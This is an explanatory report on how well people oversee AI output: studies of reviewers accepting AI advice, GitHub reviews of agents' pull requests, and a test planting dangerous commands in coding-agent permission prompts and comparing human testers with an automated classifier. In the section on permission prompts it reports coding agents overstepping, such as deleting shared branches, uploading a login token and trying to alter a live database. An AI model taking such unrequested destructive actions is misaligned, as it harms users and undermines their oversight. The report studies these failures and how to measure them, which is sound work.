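Appeals are a poor measure of how many denials were wrong because few people make them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, while the patients' complaint puts the rate at about 0.2%, citing figures for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. For 300,000 denials, those rates would mean 15,000 or 600 appeals. People who appeal may also have unusually strong cases, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone else.

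A successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean that the first doctor was careless. Cigna says its directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the test was necessary, and the first doctor may never have had that information. To judge the first doctor's work, re-reviewers should start with only what was available at the time, including any file the doctor could have opened. They can then look at any later information and decide whether Cigna should have paid.

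## Experiments with AI advice: does more time mean more errors caught?

In a typical laboratory experiment, a person sees a case and an AI recommendation, then gives a final answer. The researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can time every response, so they can test whether slower decisions are better. If a long response time is a sign of careful review, people should catch more errors in slower decisions without rejecting many more correct recommendations.

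### Agreement makes decisions fast

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Each person judged 15 students from their grades, family background and tuition debts. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and answered again. The second answer took about 54% as long when the AI agreed with the first answer as when it disagreed, after adjusting for differences between the students and for how long the first answer took.

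The slowest second answers were also the least accurate:

| Time taken over the second answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2–5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5–20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

People may have slowed down when the AI contradicted them, and in those cases one of the two was wrong. This is more likely than longer thinking having made people less accurate, since their first answers, given without any help, were about equally accurate at every speed (63% to 67%).

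An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Each case has two possible answers. A reviewer working alone is right in 80% of cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The reviewer accepts every recommendation they agree with and tosses a coin when they disagree.

| | Cases out of 100 | Typical time | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the reviewer | 74 | 4.0 s | 97% |
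| AI disagrees with the reviewer | 26 | 7.4 s | 50% |

An auditor who took slowness as a sign of care would give this reviewer the most credit for the coin tosses.

In two of the 74 fast cases, the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. Such errors are hard to catch because nothing prompts the reviewer to look again, and they are more common when people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

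Spillner and colleagues also tested whether people read the AI's explanations by hiding in one of them an instruction to choose the incorrect option. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% failed the test. But all of them had already given the right answer, and the AI had agreed. The result therefore shows that people skip explanations of things they already believe, but not what they do when the AI contradicts them.

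It isn't evidence of rubber-stamping either, because these people had already studied the student's record and reached their own conclusion. Timing only the second answer would have missed that work. In most real review queues, the case and the recommendation appear together, and nobody records whether the reviewer formed an opinion before reading the AI's.

### Slower people trusted themselves more

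In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) measured how time related to both kinds of mistake. The 52 participants looked at 40 pictures of creatures made of blocks and diagnosed an invented bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of them. Johnson analysed cases where the AI contradicted the participant's earlier diagnosis.

The results are odds ratios, which here show how many times larger or smaller the odds are when a decision takes one standard deviation longer. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. In the low-stakes group, the odds ratio was 3.09 for correctly rejecting bad advice and 0.58 for correctly accepting good advice. The table shows these effects as percentages, starting from the group's median rates.

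| Low-stakes group | Decision of average length | One standard deviation slower |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice correctly rejected | 42% | 69% |
| Good advice correctly accepted | 61% | 48% |

When people took longer to decide, they caught more errors but also refused more good advice. Both changes would follow if people who took longer simply kept their own answer more often. Based on the percentages in the table, slower decisions are better overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about a third of the cases where it and the person disagree. The estimate for bad advice is also very uncertain, since the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7.

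Johnson raised the stakes for the other participants by offering a £4.50 bonus instead of £1.50, setting a stricter accuracy target and describing the disease as life-threatening. To test whether time mattered differently in this high-stakes group, Johnson's model includes an interaction, a second odds ratio that multiplies the first. For rejecting bad advice, the interaction was 0.32, so the odds ratio for this group was 3.09 × 0.32, or 0.99. Slow decisions in this group were no better at catching bad advice than fast ones. Johnson describes the group as deferring to wrong advice more often the longer they took, but an odds ratio this close to 1 indicates no relationship in either direction.

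None of this shows that time itself changed anyone's answer. Doubting the AI may make a person both take longer and reject its advice. People can also notice that something is wrong without working out what it is. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues (2021). The annotators spent extra time on cases where the AI was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to vary how much of it people have or use.

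### What happens when people have less time

Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of the puzzles and a second-best or wrong one in the rest. Some people had a countdown suggesting they finish each puzzle within 60 seconds, although they could take longer. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

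| Group | Time per puzzle | Followed poor advice | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no countdown | 76 s | 41% | 0.77 |
| Advice first, countdown | 41 s | 59% | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no countdown | 79 s | 36% | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, countdown | 55 s | 44% | 0.76 |

Participants were randomly assigned to the countdown, so its effect can't come from doubtful people choosing to go slowly. Among people who saw the advice first, the countdown increased the rate of following poor recommendations by 18 percentage points. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, the increase was 8 points, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two increases.

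Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI's advice was usually good. Working almost twice as fast reduced accuracy mainly on the puzzles where the advice was poor.

People can also keep working quickly after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a countdown on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under the countdown stayed fairly fast when it was off. If reviewers behave the same way, they may not slow down immediately after a company drops a demanding quota.

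Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among specialists. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with at least 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimates. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

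weight given to the AI = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the person's estimate from two weeks earlier. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its figure. It averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. At these weights, a pathologist whose own estimate was 40% when the AI's was 60% would answer 49.8% without the countdown and 51% with it. The shift was statistically significant but would hardly matter in most cases.

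Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and colleagues (2023) on people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more in some conditions and less in others, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

### What happens when people take longer

Giving people extra time won't necessarily make them rely less on AI, even if rushing them makes them rely on it more. Swaroop and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people given more time for a task relied less on the AI's recommendation and more on their own knowledge. Other attempts to get people to spend longer have been less successful.

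Johnson's experiment randomly assigned participants to high or low stakes. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI, but they were no more accurate and accepted wrong advice more often than the low-stakes group. The bonus and the frightening description may have made people anxious as well as careful, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra time. It is still relevant to employers who hope to improve decisions by stressing their importance.

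Reading a longer explanation didn't reliably help either. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who saw a written explanation spent about four times as long on their second answer as people who saw none, apparently because they were reading it. They were also much more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw a written explanation switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong.

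Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared several ways of making people more careful. About 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a one-sentence disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

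The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is the share of good advice that people accepted divided by the share of bad advice they accepted, so a ratio of 1 would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Form of the advice | Time spent | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
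| With a disclaimer | About the same | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | Longer | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer removed | Much longer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that longer engagement doesn't necessarily come with better reliance, since the disclaimer took almost no extra time and was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. The conclusion about time is sound, because highlighting and removing the answer both slowed people down and made them reject more advice of every kind. The evidence that the disclaimer helps is weaker. Its ratio was barely higher than the one for removing the answer, and it was the only significant result among twelve such comparisons. On the bean-counting task, the disclaimer's ratio was also higher than the plain advice's, but the difference could have been due to chance. A fixed disclaimer would probably also lose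 its effect as people got used to it.

Removing the answer made people do something with the extra time, which a plain delay does not necessarily do. In visual search, slowing people down had little effect on how many targets they missed.

### Judging first, and a failing heart-sound AI

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is a more promising use of time, because they have to examine the case. In the alien puzzles, people under the countdown followed 44% of the poor advice if they had answered first and 59% if they hadn't. Answering first took them 14 seconds longer per puzzle. The same method failed in a medical experiment published in November 2026.

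In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from about 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

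The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. By then the AI was always wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so they caught 58% of its errors and accepted the other 42%.

Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about level throughout, but in the last block their final answers were only 52% correct, worse than their first answers. Because the AI was always wrong, the drop can only have come from people giving up correct answers when it disagreed. The group that saw the recommendation first got 65% right. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects people from a faulty AI.

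Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers as the experiment went on, even though those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have taken their growing number of disagreements with the AI partly as a sign that they themselves were doing badly.

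Judging first may have helped more with the puzzles because people could check whether they or the AI was right. The rules for each alien were on the screen, so anyone who worked through them could show that a medicine was wrong. A listener who hears a murmur that the AI doesn't report can only replay the recording, and has been told that the AI is 96% accurate.

The main results cover accuracy, confidence and trust but not response times, so they don't show whether people slowed down as the AI got worse. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so counting replays after each disagreement would have shown whether they went back to the evidence, which a longer response time alone could not show.

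### Traces of checking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of good or bad oversight in programming. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found no single behaviour that consistently marked either. A short prompt might come from someone who wasn't thinking or from someone who knew exactly what they wanted, and a long conversation might consist only of requests to fix the latest problem.

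They then watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded error that passed all the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes may be a result of catching the error rather than the reason they caught it, because the figures cover the whole task, including the time spent correcting the code and testing it again.

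What participants did with the time was more informative. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not expose that. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the records of all 71 tasks to see how far each participant got:

| Step reached | Tasks out of 71 |
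|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed 26 of 35 errors (74%) when they had produced evidence that exposed the error, but only 2 of 36 (6%) when they hadn't. Whether someone did any extra checking is a poor indicator of whether they fixed the error, since participants did some in nearly every task and still missed most of the errors.

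Confidence ratings and eye tracking were worse signals of whether participants had caught an error. Participants who missed an error rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Eye tracking gave contradictory results. Across the whole group, participants' eyes paused on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the error, but among the 16 people who fixed one error and missed another, their eyes paused on more points per minute in the task where they fixed it.

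Feedback improved the checks without making them more common. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. The share of seeded errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The share of tasks with some extra checking stayed at about 92%, so a log that only counted checks would not have shown the improvement.

Lijo measured checking more simply, by counting how often a reviewer opened the evidence. The reviewers were AI models, not people. Each received a draft containing nine financial figures and could look up the original company accounts one line at a time. Lijo told the models that each lookup took three minutes and that missing an error would lose ten hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

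In the main test, 12 of the 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew the true error rate of 30% caught all 12. When Lijo told reviewers the rate was 3%, they made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average and missed nine of the 12. Reviewers who received the same false rate with a warning to treat it as unverified missed seven. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the model wrote that the 3% rate was unverified and then looked nothing up.

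Reviewers missed 16 errors, all in reviews where they never opened a line exposing the error. In the 20 cases where they opened such a line, they corrected the figure every time. The lookup count therefore showed exactly which drafts had gone unchecked, but it didn't show that the reviewers were careless. Skipping the check was reasonable given the information they had, because 3% is below the break-even rate.

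People are less dependable at interpreting the evidence once they have it. In five of the 35 programming tasks where participants produced a result that exposed the error, they didn't see what it meant. A reviewer can therefore open and read a file and still miss the error. The reviewer also has to open the right file. In a separate test, AI reviewers limited to one lookup caught only 32% of the errors.

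An auditor using this method on ordinary items has to decide in advance what a reviewer would need to open to find a fault, such as the company's accounts for a financial figure or the patient's record for a prescription. The auditor can then count how often reviewers opened it before approving. The count will underrate reviewers when a fault is visible in the draft itself, for instance when the same figure appears under two companies. Reviewers who know about the count can also open a file without reading it. The time the file stayed open would reveal the most obvious cases, such as a page of accounts open for half a second.

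## Code written by AI agents: slower decisions with less inspection

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, to study whether people become less careful as they review more code from AI agents. The records show when someone proposed a change, when a reviewer responded, and what the reviewer decided and wrote, but not which files the reviewer opened.

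### The same reviewers, early and late

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. It shows the lines added and removed. A reviewer can approve it, request changes or only comment, and can also attach inline comments to particular lines.

Yu and colleagues studied pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to public projects in the first seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten and split each person's reviews by date into an early half and a late half. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early halves to 36.8% in the late halves. Because both halves include the same people, a change in who was reviewing can't explain the rise. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

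The researchers also divided each person's reviews into ten stages, or deciles, and pooled each stage across reviewers:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median latency rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late halves, even though the increase in approvals and the 22% drop in inline comments suggest haste.

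### Why the decisions took longer

Latency is measured from when the agent opens the pull request to when the reviewer submits the review, so it includes time spent waiting in the queue. Suppose a reviewer opens one change after 3 hours 34 minutes and reads it for 20 minutes, then opens a later change after 13 hours 25 minutes and reads it for five. Latency rises from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while active review time falls by three-quarters.

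Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or were leaving routine agent changes until last. Agents may also have submitted their work at different times of day. A change that arrives at seven in the evening instead of nine in the morning can wait an extra night without the reviewer's habits changing. GitHub also allows several reviews of the same pull request. If the data cover second reviews, their latency includes the time the agent spent revising the code.

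Long waits were common elsewhere too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers much the same period, reports that pull requests from the agent Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. Adams and colleagues found that the share of changes at Meta reviewed within 24 hours fell as changes became larger and more numerous.

Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time in the queue and less time inspecting. The longer queue time is plausible, but they did not measure active review time, so their only evidence for less time inspecting is the comments.

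### What a fall in comments can show

Inline comments take effort to write, and reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer of them per review. Reviewers with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues take the drop as a sign of declining inspection.

But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, however carefully they looked. If approvals never had inline comments and other reviews averaged 1.40 throughout, the rise in approvals alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole decline. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments, the rise would still explain about two-thirds of the decline. The fall in comments is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the rise in approvals.

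*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found no significant decline in the range of vocabulary, references to specific code or requests for action in reviewers' comments. The comments averaged about 17 or 18 words at both the start and end of a reviewer's record. This doesn't rule out rubber-stamping, because reviewers who approve code without reading it usually leave no comment to analyse.

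Some review comments instruct the agent rather than criticize its code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests were commands steering the agent, compared with 2% on pull requests from people. A reviewer who learns to give clearer instructions may need fewer of these comments.

Comments have also become sparser on code with no visible sign of AI use. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate on changes with traces of AI use and to 46% on other changes. Some of the other changes probably contained undetected AI code. Regular contributors were also submitting far more code, so comments per line could have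 fallen even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before.

### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may trust the agents more because the agents' earlier code turned out well. They may be approving changes to clear a growing backlog. Or a long run of uneventful reviews may have habituated them, making approval automatic. Justified trust and habituation are particularly hard to separate because both develop from seeing good code. They differ in whether the reviewer would still notice if the next change were bad.

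The researchers checked whether later changes were smaller and found that the median size stayed level from month to month. Smaller changes therefore don't explain the reduced inspection, although later changes could have been easier or better written.

They then tested whether approval rose with the reviewer's experience or with the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they used a statistical model to predict approval from the number of agent reviews already done and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%, which suggests that experience mattered more. However, experience and date always increase together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even if experience clearly raised approval, the reason could be justified trust as easily as habituation.

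In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of those from people in the same projects. By June the rate for human code was 29%, and by July the rate for agent code had reached 42%. The follow-up describes the human rate as having no clear direction, rather than falling, but neither paper found a rise, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. This counts against the simplest workload explanation, that tired reviewers approve whatever comes next. Overloaded reviewers could still save their attention for colleagues' code and let agents' code through.

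Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. Improvement in one agent alone wouldn't explain similar increases for all three, but they all received updates during 2025 and may have improved together. The comparison also includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers habituate as their workload grows. Their data fit this explanation, but a company study gives better support for the role of workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

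That suggests reviewers had a fixed capacity for detailed review and approved the surplus without comment. Habituation alone would more likely have reduced the commented reviews as well. But the share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84% over the same period, so people may not have commented because the software had already raised the obvious problems. Each change may also take more work to understand. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 42% of respondents said they more often had to spend extra time working out a poorly explained change since code authors began using AI, while 25% said they did so less often.

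In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human code. They see this trend as the opposite of habituation. The two can occur together, because a project that starts requiring human approval for every change may get more reviews but less attention in each. They also found that such trends can reverse depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer.

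### Did the agents' code get better?

The most important missing measurement is code quality. If agents made fewer mistakes in July than in January, reviewers with unchanged standards would approve more and comment less, which is what happened. Yu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

Some trust may have been reasonable. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal*, projects later reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, and agent code overall was less likely to contain signs of a security weakness. But these comparisons between agents and people don't show whether the agents improved during the seven months. Codex also doesn't fit the trust explanation well, since approval among its repeat reviewers rose by only 1.8 points, against 9.1 for Copilot. With 51 Codex reviewers, that difference could easily be chance.

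At the company that He and colleagues studied, reversals and follow-up bug fixes stayed level while silent approvals grew. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures don't count faults that nobody has noticed yet. The defect rate can also stay steady while reviewers catch a smaller share of faults. Suppose 20 of every 100 submitted changes are faulty at first and the reviewer catches 14. Later, only 10 are faulty and the reviewer catches 4. Six faulty changes get through both times, although the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%.

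### Studies that timed the reading

Two studies did measure active review time, but over periods too short to show habituation developing. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short files in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled certain passages as AI-generated for some participants and not for others. Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code, by up to 60% (about 15 seconds) for one 25-line passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading.

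The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra seconds helped. Participants who said they checked AI code more thoroughly mostly just looked at it for longer. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), in which 61% of 239 practitioners said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code.

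The other study, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial at Meta of AI-written fixes for problems that reviewers had raised. When reviewers could see the fixes, they spent 6.7% longer on the review page. When Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only on request, the increase shrank to 1.2%, which could be due to chance. Reviewers had been spending the extra time checking the AI's fixes, so active review time can rise because there is more to read, even if reviewers are no more careful with each line.

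### Data that would separate the explanations

A company that runs its own review software could collect much better evidence than GitHub's public records contain. The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Measure | Justified trust | Workload | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the change open | Shorter for routine changes, but not for risky ones | Shorter when the queue is long | Shorter as agent reviews accumulate, even when the queue is short |
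| Files viewed | Reviewers still open the risky files | Fewer on busy days | Fewer on all days, including risky files |
| Later defects in approved changes | No increase | More from busy days | More from late in a reviewer's record |
| Repeat review of a sample | Few faults, and reviewers still catch the serious ones | Missed faults cluster on busy days | Missed faults become more common with experience |

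The most direct way to separate the effects of workload and habituation is to compare the same reviewer's busy and quiet days, because a habit should persist when the queue is short. Data on how long changes stay open need the same cleaning as alert logs.

Having experts review a random sample of pull requests again, as with insurance denials, would fill the largest gap. The sample would mix early and late pull requests, with their dates hidden from the experts. It must include changes that the reviewer sent back, because approved changes alone can't show how many faults the reviewer caught. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of faulty changes from 10% to 5% would require about 430 early and 430 late pull requests. Experts miss faults too, so defects found later are still worth tracking.

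Planting faults in the code would directly measure the share that reviewers catch, as in tests of coding agents' permission prompts. Bodkin and colleagues propose another check, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. A reviewer who can't say what a recently approved change does probably didn't examine it closely, even if the change waited a long time for approval. Auditors would need to ask soon after the approval, before an attentive reviewer forgets.

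## Coding-agent permission prompts: one dangerous command planted in each session

While writing code, a coding agent also runs commands on the programmer's computer. A command can delete data or send a file to the wrong place without leaving a trace in the finished code, so someone who later reviews the pull request may not notice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's incident log in which its models went further than the user intended. They deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

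Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. The prompt shows the proposed action, and the user approves or rejects it. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and users can turn off prompts for kinds of commands they trust. A programmer can still get dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

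Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans in which Claude sets out what it intends to do. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which may well be true, but neither rate proves it.

Attentive users will approve 97% of commands if they want 97% of them. Catching dangerous commands hardly changes the approval rate, because they are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user rejects 3% of the others for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different tool. The approval rate is 97.0% if the user misses every dangerous command and 96.9% if the user catches them all.

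The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't prove closer attention either. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a plan has 16 independent steps and the user objects to 3% of steps, the same rate as for commands, the chance of rejecting the plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the work hasn't started.

Plans also give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative approval screens, while most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A user could study that line for a minute without learning whether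 it was safe.

In March, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of prompts may have changed. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The figures may leave out some of the least attentive users, since 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

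### One planted command for each tester

To find out which dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the session was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm, which is one of the conditions for a fair seeded test. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether each action can go ahead, on the same commands.

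The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
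| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Letting either the tester or the classifier stop a command would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

The estimate of the group's catch rate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 16%. But each tester had only one planted command, so the results can't show how catch rates vary between individuals. Every tester may have had the same 13.6% chance of noticing the command, or 143 testers may have been able to catch any dangerous command and the other 910 none. A second planted command would distinguish these cases, since about 19 testers would catch both in the first case and 143 in the second. The difference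 matters to a company deciding whether to choose its reviewers more carefully or redesign its prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report a false rejection rate in this study for either the testers or the classifier. In an earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%.

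The 89% therefore depends on which commands Anthropic planted, and clearly dangerous ones are probably easier to judge than most. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where it is less obvious what the user has authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

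### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they could reasonably assume that a destructive command would do no real harm, whereas a programmer who approves one at work could lose months of files. Some of the 910 approvals may reflect that judgement, in which case 13.6% underestimates the figure for real work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

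Their experience is uncertain too, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article, but they are called developers in a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the commands.

Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a product to support. The article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Still, the testers caught so few of them that the practical conclusion could hold even if the measured rate is far off. If programmers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of the dangerous commands.

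Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks.

### Fewer catches later in the session

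Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, and a larger share of them in the later group could have lowered the block rate even if nobody's attention changed.

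Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear, or how many testers saw it late in the session. If 100 did and five blocked it, the late-session catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, a clear drop. If only 20 did and one blocked it, the rate could be as high as 25%, and there might have been no drop.

Even if the decline is real, tiredness during the session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of the early testers approved the command too. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the command.

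Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue could affect the best number of prompts. The model assumes that a reviewer's catch rate depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

catch rate after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before attention starts to decline. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 reviews, and 20% after 65 or more. Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous by Turan's own labels. A software guard allowed some actions automatically and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer.

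| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
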